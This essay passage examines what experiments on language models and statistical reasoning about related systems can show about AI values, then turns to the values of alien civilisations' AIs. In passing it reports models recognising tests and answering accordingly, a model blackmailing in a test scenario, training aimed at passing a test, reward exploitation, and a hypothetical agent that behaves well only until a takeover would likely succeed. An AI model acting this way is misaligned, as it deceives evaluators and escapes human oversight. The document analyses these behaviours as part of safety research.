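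A mind that answers this way still wants someone to flourish, which people care about too. But it might give human survival for its own sake a smaller weight w than most people would hope. If digital minds could have much more welfare with the same resources, a concern for welfare in general would be a reason to replace people with them.

This evidence is very weak, as Gundlach acknowledges. He spent about two weeks on the test, which costs less than $20 to run. Language models wrote all the code, and OpenAI's Astra refined the wording of his own questions. He has not yet tested whether models give the same answers when the questions are reworded or the scenarios are more realistic. Philosophers have also written a good deal in defence of digital minds, and a model trained on their work may repeat their argument when a question resembles theirs.

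Similar caution applies to a lighter experiment by ModelCompare, which asked 12 models for their most controversial opinion about humans. According to Tom's Guide's *12 AI models were asked what they really think about humans* (2026), 29 of the 35 answers were that people care more about belonging to a group than about the truth. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, so newer models from different companies still resemble each other. But an agent could hold this belief about people with either affection or contempt for them.

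### Values, or a trained way of answering?

A model's answers can be consistent without coming from anything that guides its conduct. *do llms have stable preferences*, which compares models' choices between tasks, warns that treating such choices as signs of inner preferences is merely convenient. Inferring preferences from choices is risky because of three problems, which need different checks.

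Mazeika and colleagues tested whether wording affects the values that models show. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long programming logs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave highly similar rankings throughout, but every version was still a forced choice between the same outcomes. Larger changes in method matter more. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how researchers elicited them, and other work in which models' stated preferences differed substantially from those revealed by their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) looks for such gaps by adding context to general questions about risk, fairness and cooperation.

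Role-play is a deeper problem, because one network can produce very different rankings, each of which makes sense for the character it is playing. Mazeika and colleagues also told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular American politician and asked it the same kind of question. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) also cites several studies in which assigning a persona substantially changed a model's expressed preferences.

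The method therefore measures the values of whichever character is answering. For most purposes that is the Assistant, whose values matter because it gives the advice. On the "shoggoth" view, though, the forced choices would describe only a mask. The Assistant may not even be a very definite character. *llms roleplay characters* argues that the major developers other than Anthropic put almost no effort into making it coherent and left the model to infer what such a character would be like.

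The third problem is that a model may recognise a test and answer accordingly. Real users hardly ever ask a model to choose between a kayak and an asteroid and reply with a single letter. Asking more questions doesn't help, because recognition would push all the answers the same way and make them look more consistent. Hiding a forced choice behind a programming log doesn't help much either, since the model still sees the choice when it gets there. Models can respond to being tested, or to what they take the test to be, as they apparently did in the Hugging Face attack and the blackmail scenario.

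Models' recognition that they are being tested can't easily explain every result, though. A model that wanted to impress its examiners is unlikely to have valued lives as GPT-4o did. That pattern emerged only when the researchers combined a great many answers, so even a model that was trying to hide it would have had difficulty. A flattering result from a direct question therefore deserves more suspicion than an embarrassing one from thousands of indirect questions.

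The best check would be to hide the test inside ordinary work and see whether the preference still appears. Slama and colleagues' tasks come closest to this, and the preferences mostly disappeared in them. This could be because the preferences were only a way of answering questions about preferences, or because they were real but too weak to override the habit of doing a task well. The advice and refusals count against the first explanation, since nobody asked the models what they preferred, but the evidence from advice is limited because giving advice is still a kind of talking.

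The models agree most about broad outcomes, although shared training may explain much of that. The next section covers how far such agreement counts as independent evidence.

| Subject | What the models share | Where they differ | How firmly established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of outcomes | Larger models rank outcomes consistently, and much alike | Smaller models are less consistent | Two teams found consistency, but it may fail for trade-offs about AIs themselves; the similarity rests on superseded models |
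| Worth of different lives | Unknown | GPT-4o ranked nationalities and religions very unequally | One superseded model; the exact ratios are doubtful |
| Conduct when values conflict | No broad split on over three quarters of requests | Claude leans towards ethics, OpenAI's models towards efficiency | Very large sample, but one AI scorer and superseded models |
| Advice and refusals | All five models tested favour what they prefer | Safety filters can cause refusals that look like values | One direct study, from 2026 |
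| Performance in tasks | No large effect of preferences | Tiny effects in opposite directions on BoolQ | Unsettled, since persistence did vary in another study |
| Risk | None of nine models takes more risk for a person than for itself | How much the stakes and the beneficiary matter | One recent study, confined to hypothetical choices |
| Digital minds replacing people | Relative comfort, if welfare rises enough | The gain required, human authority, enforcing a pause | Very weakly: one exploratory test with no check on wording |

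## How much can a few related systems tell us about unseen ones?

Today's models agree about many outcomes, and most of them behave well most of the time. Whether we can infer anything from this about minds nobody has examined is a sampling problem, and statisticians have studied simpler versions of it since the 18th century. Their oldest answer assumes ideal conditions, few of which hold for AI. We start with all of these conditions and remove them one at a time to show what each contributes.

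### Five good results out of five

Suppose an examiner tests five AI systems and finds all five benign. "Benign" can mean any trait the examiner cares about, such as giving human life decisive weight, and we assume for now that the tests are accurate. How likely is a sixth system to be benign too?

Let p be the share of benign systems in the population that all six come from. The examiner doesn't know p, and so treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. For a given p, the probability of five benign systems in a row is p⁵. The integral of p⁵ from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so after the five tests the probability density of p is 6p⁵, which favours high values. The probability that the sixth system is benign is the average of p under this new distribution:

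∫₀¹ p × 6p⁵ dp = 6/7, or about 86%.

After s successes in n trials, the same calculation gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability that the next trial succeeds. This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to calculate the probability that the sun would rise tomorrow. According to Zabell (1989), the classical derivation requires the trials to be independent for any given p and every value of p to be equally likely beforehand.

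The rule also relies on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping observed and unobserved cases would not change the probabilities. The examiner must consider "five benign systems, then a dangerous one" as likely as "a dangerous system, then five benign ones". Anyone who expects later systems to be more dangerous because they will be more capable rejects this assumption.

With so few trials, the prior matters a great deal. The uniform prior works as if the examiner had already seen one benign system and one dangerous one. A pessimist whose prior is equivalent to one benign system and nine dangerous ones would give the sixth system a 40% chance of being benign, and an optimist with the opposite prior would give it 93%. (Choosing between these priors is as hard as choosing a measure over goals.)

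The rule is also less reassuring about many systems than about one. After five good results, the probability that the next k systems are all benign is 6/(6 + k). That is 50% for the next six and about 6% for the next hundred, and it approaches zero as k grows. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau discuss this consequence in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024), along with an alternative that Haldane, a biologist, proposed in 1932. His alternative gives a positive probability to the claim that every future case will be the same, but to get such a result, the examiner must give that claim some probability before looking at any cases. If a single dangerous superintelligence would be enough for a catastrophe, we need all of them to be benign, and a run of good results can't establish that without some prior reason to expect them all to be alike.

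### When twenty systems count as one

Now suppose that the systems resemble one another because they have a common origin. Let r be the correlation between the results of any two of them. It is 0 if they are no more alike than two random members of the population, and 1 if they always give the same result. If each result has variance σ², the average of n results has variance

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

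For independent cases, the variance would be just σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the related ones, and comparing the two variances gives

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Twenty models with a correlation of 0.8 therefore count as 20/16.2, or about 1.2 independent ones.

Suppose that none of the twenty fails. If they are independent and the true failure rate is f, the probability of no failures is (1 − f)²⁰. This drops below 5% once f exceeds about 14%, so 14% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Replacing 20 with the effective sample size raises the bound to about 91%.

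| Correlation between systems | 20 systems count as | Upper bound on failure rate after no failures | 1,000 systems count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14% | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 51% | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 72% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 91% | 1.25 |

The bounds for related systems are only rough illustrations. The formula describes the variance of an average, not the probability of seeing no failures, and a real sample can't contain 1.2 systems. Another kind of dependence with the same correlation can give a different bound. For example, if there is an 80% chance that all twenty systems are copies of one randomly chosen system and a 20% chance that they are independent, the correlation is still 0.8 but the bound is 94%. Either way, twenty successes among close relatives are consistent with almost any failure rate in the wider population.

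The last column of the table is the more discouraging one. However many systems we add, the effective sample size never exceeds 1/r.

The correlation also depends on which population we want to know about. If you measure the heights of twenty siblings, you learn little about average human height but a good deal about the likely height of a twenty-first sibling. Similarly, twenty language models might count as roughly one case if the question is about all artificial minds, but as far more than one if it is about next year's chatbots.

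### Species and models with common ancestors

Biologists faced this problem when comparing species. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, imagines a researcher studying how brain size varies with body size in eight species. The species provide eight independent data points if they all split from one ancestor at the same time and then evolved separately, but very nearly four if they are four pairs of close relatives. In his worst case, 40 species form two groups of 20. Brain size seems to increase with body size across all 40, but there is no significant relationship within either group, and the data are worth "more nearly 3 than 40" independent points.

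Choosing species at random doesn't make them independent. Felsenstein supposes that two ancestral species each give rise to 100 nearly identical daughters. A researcher who picks 50 of the 200 at random has in effect sampled only two species, without knowing it.

A researcher who picked language models at random from a public catalogue would have the same difficulty. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) observe that most new models inherit training data or starting weights from earlier ones. They adapted a method from population genetics to measure how closely models are related. They gave each model the beginnings of many short texts and recorded how it continued them, treating each beginning as a gene and each continuation as a variant of that gene. From these outputs alone, they correctly reconstructed the known family tree of five models in the Mistral family and sorted most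 of 111 open and 45 closed models into their families. The distances between models also predicted benchmark scores for families left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.68 between predicted and actual scores. Relatedness therefore helps predict what models can do, though this study didn't examine what they value.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of relatedness than shared correct answers, because two unrelated models can both correctly name the capital of France. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions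 that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that continues, each new generation of models will add less independent evidence than we would expect from the number of developers.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula for effective sample size to nine models from seven families, on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with similarly correlated errors would never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected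 number would have been less than one. Across three datasets, the models counted as 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for people.

How many judges a group of models counts as depends on the task and on how researchers define an error. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 models counted as 2.0–2.2 judges when each answer was simply right or wrong, but as 2.3–3.8 by a measure that used the whole distribution of answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 4.7 for 16 judges from five families. On a safety dataset in the same study, an average of 6.3 correct votes carried as much weight as 2.4 independent ones.

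Using any of these correlations in a forecast about values would be a mistake. Values have no answer key, so nobody can separate shared errors from agreement that any sensible mind would reach. The correlation between models' values might be higher or lower than 0.391. The studies do establish that counting companies, or even model families, is a poor way to count independent cases.

Answers to open-ended requests are a little better as evidence of preferences, since there is no correct answer to converge on. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared answers to 100 such requests and found an average similarity of 71–82% between different models. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly replied that time is a river.

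Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original comparison was too easy. Jiang and colleagues had compared the similarity of answers to the same request with that of answers to unrelated requests, which would have little in common anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20–32% of these pairs counted as highly similar. The original pairs passed the same threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 15 models from three companies, 80.5% of the answers about time mentioned a river.

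Neither team collected people's answers to the same requests, and perhaps most people would choose a river too. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. A study of models' values needs a similar baseline. If larger models rank outcomes alike, some of that agreement may come from the questions themselves, and no one has an unrelated artificial mind to compare them with.

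Felsenstein allows one exception to his argument, which is that ancestry doesn't matter if a trait responds almost immediately to the present environment. For a language model, this would mean that post-training completely replaced the values the model had learned earlier. Kutasov and colleagues' findings count against this, because they traced much of Claude's blackmail to what the model had learned in pretraining. Even if the exception did hold, developers who want much the same kind of assistant would produce similar models, so agreement among those models would be evidence about the market for assistants and little evidence about other minds.

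### Systems that nobody gets to count

Relatedness among the sampled systems makes an estimate less certain but doesn't necessarily bias it. *Correcting for Phylogenetic Autocorrelation in Species Sensitivity Distributions*, a paper on how different species react to poisons, explains that the average of a related sample is still unbiased, although the sample is equivalent to fewer independent observations. Selective sampling is a worse problem because it can bias the average, and a larger sample selected in the same way will have the same bias.

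A hypothetical developer trains 100 candidate systems, 50 benign and 50 dangerous. Every benign system passes its safety test, but so do five of the dangerous ones. The developer releases the 55 that pass. If outsiders repeat the test and get the same results, they will see 55 passes out of 55. Using the rule of succession, they will estimate a 98% chance that the next system is benign, although only 50% of the developer's candidates were. They would have seen a perfect record even if 90% of the candidates had been dangerous, so they can't use it to estimate how often training goes wrong.

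The released systems are safer than the candidates, since 50 of the 55 are benign. That can reassure a user choosing a chatbot, but a forecaster who wants to know what this kind of training tends to produce also needs the 45 rejected systems. A developer may also keep adjusting one model until it passes. A good score may then show only that the developer trained the model for the test, as seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and blackmail.

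Researchers also select what they study, often for convenience. Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019), in *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology*, recall that biologists used to choose species because they were easy to buy or already in the literature. In 1950, the psychologist Frank Beach complained that comparative psychologists studied almost nothing except learning in the Norway rat, and proposed renaming their journal the *Journal of Rat Learning*. AI researchers also study the models they can download or pay to use. Their choices can hide danger or exaggerate it, as the hand-picked questions in the insecure-code experiment did.

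Life on Earth is a more extreme case. Anyone who wonders how common life is must live on a planet that has it, whether life arises on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion. Observing life on our own planet is therefore weak evidence of how common it is. All known living things also descend from a common ancestor, so the genetic code shared by millions of species is effectively one case. We can learn more about what might evolve elsewhere from traits that evolved separately many times, such as eyes, although they all evolved on the same planet with the same chemistry.

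A catastrophe that left no survivors would never appear in anyone's records. The fact that no AI has killed everyone is therefore weaker evidence of safety than an ordinary clean record would be, though philosophers disagree about how much weaker. People survive smaller failures and can count them, so these failures are a better guide to how often systems go wrong.

### From weak systems to strong ones

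Even a large random sample of independent systems would represent only the population it came from. Unseen minds may be more capable, or made by methods that don't exist yet. They may also have opportunities that no present system has, which can change behaviour without changing values. The animal that liked sweetness, for example, went wrong when it found a drink containing sucralose, though its preferences hadn't changed.

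When behaviour changes gradually with capability, researchers may be able to predict the next system from the trend across earlier, less capable ones, without assuming exchangeability. But an agent that weighs its chances of success may change abruptly. The contented agent in the earlier takeover example wouldn't try to seize power with a 50% chance of success, but would with a 95% chance. Researchers who watched versions of it with chances of 10%, 40% and 80% would see no attempts, and the trend would lead them to wrongly expect none from the version with a 95% chance.

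Observing more weak systems can't help us choose between hypotheses that make the same predictions about weak systems. Suppose there are two possible explanations for why present systems behave well. According to Care, they value people for their own sake. According to Restraint, they behave well because anything else would fail with their present abilities. The probabilities below are invented.

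| Observation | Probability if Care is true | Probability if Restraint is true |
|---|---|---|
| A weak system behaves well | 99% | 99% |
| A strong system behaves well | 99% | 10% |

A forecaster who starts out thinking the explanations equally likely will give a strong system a 54.5% chance of behaving well, the average of 99% and 10%. By Bayes' theorem, each observation multiplies the odds of Care against Restraint by the ratio of the two probabilities in its row. When a weak system behaves well, the ratio is 0.99/0.99 = 1, so the odds don't change. Even after a thousand weak systems have behaved well, the forecast for a strong system is still 54.5%. The rule of succession would give 99.9%, because it treats the strong system as another draw from the same population.

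Real hypotheses seldom make identical predictions, as these do. The restraint hypothesis might predict that a system behaves slightly worse when it thinks nobody is watching, and enough independent observations would reveal the difference. But if the systems are as closely related as the twenty models with a correlation of 0.8, a thousand of them provide little more information than one.

### Testing a mechanism

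Laplace calculated from 5,000 years of sunrises that the odds were about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. He added that anyone who understood what regulates the days and seasons should be far more confident. Such a person relies on an explanation rather than the number of sunrises, and could also say when the pattern would fail, such as in the Arctic in winter. A small sample can be very informative if it tests such an explanation.

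Suppose the good behaviour comes from the human text that models learn in pretraining if Care is true, and from penalties for misbehaviour in post-training if Restraint is true. Researchers then train a twin of an existing weak system on the same text but without the penalties. Say the twin has a 90% chance of behaving well under Care and a 20% chance under Restraint.

If the twin behaves well, the odds in favour of Care rise to 4.5 to one, and the forecast that a strong system will behave well rises from 54.5% to about 83%. If it behaves badly, the odds become eight to one against Care, and the forecast falls to about 20%. Either way, the forecaster learns more from one weak system with a different origin than from a thousand with the same origin.

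The result is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. Training with a different seed can produce a different result, as it did in the insecure-code experiments, so researchers would need several pairs of twins before they could attribute a difference to the penalties. The experiment also depends on the assumption that a system which cares about people will still care about them when it becomes strong. No experiment on weak systems alone can directly test this assumption, which is in the second row of the table.

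Relatedness helps when we want to measure the effect of a change in training, though it makes it much harder to estimate how common something is. The difference between two results has variance 2σ²(1 − r), where σ² is the variance of each result and r is the correlation between them. That is 2σ² for unrelated systems, but only 0.4σ² for twins with a correlation of 0.8, because the effects of their shared ancestry cancel out. One pair of twins therefore measures the effect as precisely as five pairs of unrelated systems.

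Felsenstein's own method for handling related species uses the same idea. The difference between two sister species depends only on what has happened since they split, so he compares such differences instead of the species themselves. Eight species give seven independent differences if the biologist knows the family tree and the traits have changed by a random walk. AI developers have an advantage over biologists because they have records of how their own models descend from one another and can create new branches when they have the money.

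Without such twins, it is hard to say what caused a difference. Huey and colleagues describe a physiologist who looks for adaptations to diving by comparing a muskrat with a guinea pig. The muskrat dives, but it is also wild and lives at low altitude, while guinea pigs are domesticated and come from high altitude, and the two animals' ancestors separated tens of millions of years ago. Comparing Claude with Grok to find out what Anthropic's constitution does has much the same problem, because Anthropic and xAI also use different data and training methods.

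Biologists once thought several traits of the Galápagos marine iguana were special adaptations to diving. They later found the same traits in many related lizards that don't dive. Likewise, a developer who credits safety training with a model's good behaviour should check whether the model behaved that way before the training.

A result about a mechanism applies to a very different mind only if the mechanism also operates there. If human text explains why present models seem to care about people, that supports a hopeful forecast for a much larger model trained on human text, but it removes the reason to expect a mind that has never read any to resemble present models. Counting benign models would not distinguish these two cases.

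### Which systems to examine next

Adding a twenty-first model to a sample of twenty related ones, all with a correlation of 0.8, raises the effective sample size by about 0.0007. Adding a completely unrelated system would raise it by 1, well over a thousand times as much, if the forecaster weighted it properly. Nobody has a completely unrelated system of comparable ability, so in practice the choice is between more and less closely related ones.

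*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* reports that researchers could make some panels of LLM judges both more accurate and more independent by replacing at most two members. The removed models were among the six most accurate individually, while their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strongest models' judgments largely overlapped. Someone studying artificial minds in general might therefore learn more from a mediocre system with an unusual history than from the latest leading chatbot.

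The most useful training histories would separate influences that have so far occurred together. Nearly every capable assistant has learned from human text and then had post-training meant to make it helpful and harmless, so we can't tell from assistants alone which matters more. An agent that learned a wide range of skills from reward alone, with no human text, would show what post-training can do by itself. A language model whose pretraining text contained no stories about AI would help show how much those stories influence current models. Game-playing networks already learn without human text, but their games are too narrow to raise questions about human life.

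Developers could correct for selection without training anything new by letting outsiders examine the candidates that failed their tests and earlier versions of those that passed. This would probably be the cheapest way to improve the evidence, though companies have obvious reasons to keep their failures private.

To learn about stronger systems, researchers eventually have to test them in situations where misbehaviour appears likely to succeed. If researchers increased capability in small steps and left the rest of the design unchanged, they could more easily catch and explain a sudden change. But a capable system may behave well because it recognises that an opportunity is staged, and giving it a real opportunity could cause real harm. The observations that would best distinguish Care from Restraint are therefore also the most dangerous to collect, so researchers have good reason to learn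 as much as they can from weak twins first.

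## What could be known about the values of minds from other civilisations?

Astronomers have found no other civilisation, so forecasters have no sample of the minds one might build, nor even weaker versions to test. They have only some general ideas about how such a mind might come to exist, and only one planet, Earth, on which to check them.

### Why anyone asks

Buhler's *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* starts from models by Robin Hanson and Tristan Cook of how civilisations spread through space. If the models are right, an expanding humanity will eventually meet other expanding civilisations, or more likely their AIs, and if humanity stays at home, aliens will eventually colonise our part of the universe. Whether two AIs that meet will cooperate or fight depends partly on their values. Alien values also affect how bad human extinction would be for the distant future,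 since aliens might fill the empty space with things as good as anything we would have put there, or much worse. Buhler also asks whether humanity should concentrate on whatever the aliens are likely to neglect.

Buhler knew of nobody working on these questions. Vinding, in *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, also finds almost no work on the motives of civilisations whose technology is close to the best possible. Buhler doesn't think difficulty explains the neglect, because alien values seem no harder to study than alien expansion. That is doubtful, because Hanson's model of alien expansion has some facts to explain, such as an empty-looking sky and humanity's apparently early arrival in the history of the universe, and nobody has a comparable fact about alien values.

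A reader of Buhler's essay objects that a human-made superintelligence would be the one to meet aliens, and would be much better than we are at working out what they want. That is a good reason not to plan the meeting now, but it doesn't help with earlier decisions, such as what kind of superintelligence to build.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) gives another, stranger reason to care about the values of other civilisations, even those we never meet. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A player who faces an exact copy of herself can expect it to choose as she does, so she arguably has a reason to cooperate. Oesterheld argues that a large enough universe contains agents who think about such cases much as we do, so if we promote their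 values here, that is evidence that they promote ours where they are. The argument fails if our choices and theirs are only weakly correlated. Even if it succeeds, we can't act on it without some idea of what they value.

Bostrom has made two proposals that depend on the same knowledge. The first, in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014), is a fallback in case nobody works out how to give an AI human values. Its makers would instead give it the goal of doing what superintelligences elsewhere would tell it to do if it could ask them. The hope is that some of them would be friendly to us and better than we are at encoding values.

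In another version, the AI wants alien AIs to build a "cookie", an object that takes few resources to make, such as a particular data file. The aliens can predict this, so they build the cookie in return for influence over what the AI does here, without ever exchanging messages with it. The AI maximises roughly U₁ × (1 + γU₂), where U₁ might be the number of paperclips it makes, U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that build the cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter.

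Bostrom supposes that γ is 0.1 and that the AI controls 100 billion galaxies. Persuading another 1% of alien AIs to build the cookie raises its utility by 0.1%, so it should be willing to give up about 100 million galaxies. (Bostrom's paper has a billion, ten times what his formula gives.) He then assumes that the aliens capture 1% of the gains, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1% of the influence within that group. On the corrected figure, this leaves 100 galaxies for us.

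Two of those three percentages are guesses about alien values. The example still works with much more pessimistic guesses. If only one alien AI in a million were friendly, we would still get a hundredth of a galaxy, or something like a billion stars. But the example assumes that the other alien AIs are, on balance, indifferent to us. If slightly more of them wanted us gone than wanted us helped, the same trade would work against us.

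Bostrom makes a second, broader proposal in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He defines the cosmic host as the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. These might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists and may support norms that we have moral and prudential reasons to respect, so we should build a superintelligence that respects them too. A superintelligence would be better than we are at discovering these norms, but we would have to decide to make it defer to them before it could tell us what they are.

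These writers use "distant minds" to refer to different groups. Buhler needs to know the values of minds that spread, while Oesterheld needs to know the values of minds that reason in a particular way and care about places they can't reach. The cosmic host consists of powerful minds. A forecast could be accurate for one of these groups but not for another.

### What the builders might have in common

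If natural selection produced the aliens, they probably care about food, avoiding injury and their offspring, for the reasons given earlier. If they also built AI, they must have had some way of working together and passing on what they learned, because building AI takes more knowledge than one creature is likely to acquire alone.

A species can cooperate without caring about strangers. Nate Soares suggests that humans came to care about a wide circle of others because of an unusual combination of circumstances. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families, they weren't clever enough to calculate how much each act of generosity would benefit their genes, and they developed civilisation before natural selection had time to narrow their sympathies again. Members of a hive species might cooperate even better than we do, because they are all close relatives, yet feel nothing for outsiders.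 Soares tentatively guesses that most aliens would not be glad to find us, that many would trade with us grudgingly and kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller number would be friends.

Like other evolutionary accounts of human kindness, this one is plausible but was devised after the fact. It mainly helps us identify what we would want to know about an alien species. If we learned that its members raised unrelated young, for example, we should become more hopeful.

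### From the builders to their machines

Even perfect knowledge of the builders would be of limited use if they couldn't pass their values on to their AIs. Soares guesses that about a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with a misaligned AI. He thinks some species will be more careful or better coordinated than we are. For instance, a hive species might not need to race to build AI, because it would have no rival laboratories.

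If builders everywhere fall back on whatever goal is easiest to program, misaligned AIs from different civilisations might have more in common than aligned ones do. Bostrom raises the possibility that almost all alignment failures, across civilisations, produce AIs that are misaligned "in the same direction", but only as something we can't yet rule out.

The human vices that language models show probably come from human text, so a language model trained on another civilisation's text would have that civilisation's vices instead. A tendency to exploit the scoring system is more likely to be universal, because any civilisation that trains its machines by reward has to score them somehow.

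If every failed AI does end up wanting high reward, we could in a sense predict its values, but the prediction would be less useful than it sounds. Bostrom points out that if existing superintelligences all want high reward for themselves, they gain little from our building another that wants high reward for itself. Similarly, two shopkeepers who each want to be the richest person in town are rivals, even though they have the same ambition.

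Bostrom's practical advice depends on what other civilisations' AIs value. If failed AIs all shared one goal that didn't refer to themselves, such as filling space with a certain pattern, a host made up mostly of them might prefer our AI to fail in the same way. If they have competing goals and always want more resources, the host would probably prefer us to succeed, because human wants are fairly easy to satisfy by comparison. Most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. So we can't tell whether the host would want us to solve the alignment problem unless we know how other civilisations' attempts turned out.

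### The minds that spread

Selection could help us predict some of a civilisation's values even if we don't know its origins. If ten civilisations in a hundred want to expand, those ten will end up with nearly all of the territory, and anyone we meet will probably be one of them. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have argued that even a society that decides against expansion may contain a splinter group that leaves anyway once leaving takes few enough resources.

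Others doubt that unlimited expansion is possible or attractive. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum point to limits on energy and materials and to the difficulty of coordinating across light years. Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković have proposed that advanced civilisations might lie dormant for billions of years, until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. But a dormant civilisation would still need to stop others from taking its resources. If it secured them before going dormant, it would be large even though it showed little activity.

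We can infer from selection for expansion that a mind expands, but not why. One might do so to calculate pi, another to prevent suffering on distant worlds, and a third because it likes exploring. We learn something about their values only if some values make expansion more likely than others. A mind that objects to disturbing inhabited planets would expand more slowly than one that doesn't, so selection probably favours minds without that objection.

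The strength of selection also depends on whether the colonists vary. If they are independent groups racing for the best sites, those that put all their resources into speed will lead, and after enough rounds the leaders may care about little else. But a superintelligence that wanted to keep its goal could send out exact copies of itself that check one another for errors. The colonists would then differ so little that selection would have almost no effect after the first launch. We can therefore learn more from selection about which civilisations spread than about how their values change as they spread.

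### What reasoning alone might supply

The instrumental reasons discussed earlier are attractive here because they don't depend on where a mind came from. Vinding thinks that assuming optimised technology narrows the possibilities considerably, because civilisations that had learned all of physics would have much the same tools, whatever they used them for. Soares uses a similar idea to predict that mature civilisations will rarely fight. Neither side could easily destroy the other, so both would gain more by trading.

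This forecast is about how equals behave towards each other, which need not reveal what they value. Soares imagines a species of ant-people who trade with us peacefully but would lay their eggs in our corpses if our defences ever failed. An observer who saw only the trade would learn nothing about that wish. The forecast also does not apply when a mature civilisation meets a young one, and we would be the young one if anyone arrived this century.

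If there are moral truths, and sufficiently good reasoners both discover them and act on them, then distant superintelligences would share values regardless of their origins. Bostrom mentions the old idea that enlightened individuals converge on one set of preferences. He also suggests that societies with AI advisers and the means to redesign themselves might move towards shared values. He doesn't regard humanity's present disagreements as strong evidence against this, because those conditions don't exist yet.

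That is fair, but it also weakens the evidence for convergence. People in many societies have arrived at similar moral rules, though they all had human brains. The power to redesign oneself could also make differences permanent, for example if a fanatic removed his own capacity for doubt.

Bostrom asks why our species, with its odd evolutionary history, should be better at discovering moral truths than the average member of the host, which knows more than we do about almost everything else. There is no good reason to think we are. Still, a mind might know the moral facts and not care about them, as Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis allows. He accepts that a superintelligence may need moral motives of its own before it complies for moral reasons. Soares denies that any values are built into the universe. He adds that if they were, we would have no more reason to adopt them than to adopt a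 utility function that happened to be spelled out in a pile of sand.

### Adding up the origins

A forecaster who doesn't know a mind's origin can average over the possibilities:

P(V) = Σ P(Oᵢ) × P(V | Oᵢ),

where each Oᵢ is a possible origin. Let V be the property of valuing other civilisations' people for their own sake. All of the figures below are invented, and the last column follows from the two before it.

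| Origin of the mind | Chance of valuing others | Share of all distant minds | Chance of spreading far | Share of those that spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builders' values, passed on intact | 40% | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| A failed attempt to pass them on | 2% | 40% | 80% | 56% |
| Competition among self-copying machines | 5% | 10% | 100% | 18% |

Averaged over all distant minds, the chance that a mind values others is about 21%. For minds that spread far, it is about 13%, because most of them come from the two less friendly origins. If these figures are even roughly right, someone asking Buhler's question should therefore expect less friendly minds than someone asking about distant minds in general.

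Most of the 13% comes from the first row. If the chance that well-preserved alien values include concern for others is 10% instead of 40%, the total falls to about 5%, and if it is 70%, the total rises to about 20%. Learning how often evolution produces broad sympathy would therefore be more useful for this forecast than learning the exact values of failed AIs.

The table leaves out moral convergence, which would affect every row. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that all superintelligences come to value others through reasoning. Her estimate for minds that spread then rises from 13% to 21%, with nearly half of the new figure coming from moral convergence. Two people who agree about everything else in this section could still make very different forecasts because they disagree about metaethics.

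The 40% is also ambiguous. It could mean that 40% of such civilisations pass on concern for others, or that there is a 40% chance that nearly all of them do and a 60% chance that nearly none do. The average is the same, but if there were a hundred such civilisations, some would almost certainly be friendly on the first reading, while on the second there would be a 60% chance that hardly any were. Bostrom's Hail Mary needs only a few friendly AIs, so it is much more likely to work on the first reading. Our uncertainty is mostly of the second kind, because we don't know how evolution usually turns out, and a larger number of civilisations wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

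### Soares and Bensinger's estimates

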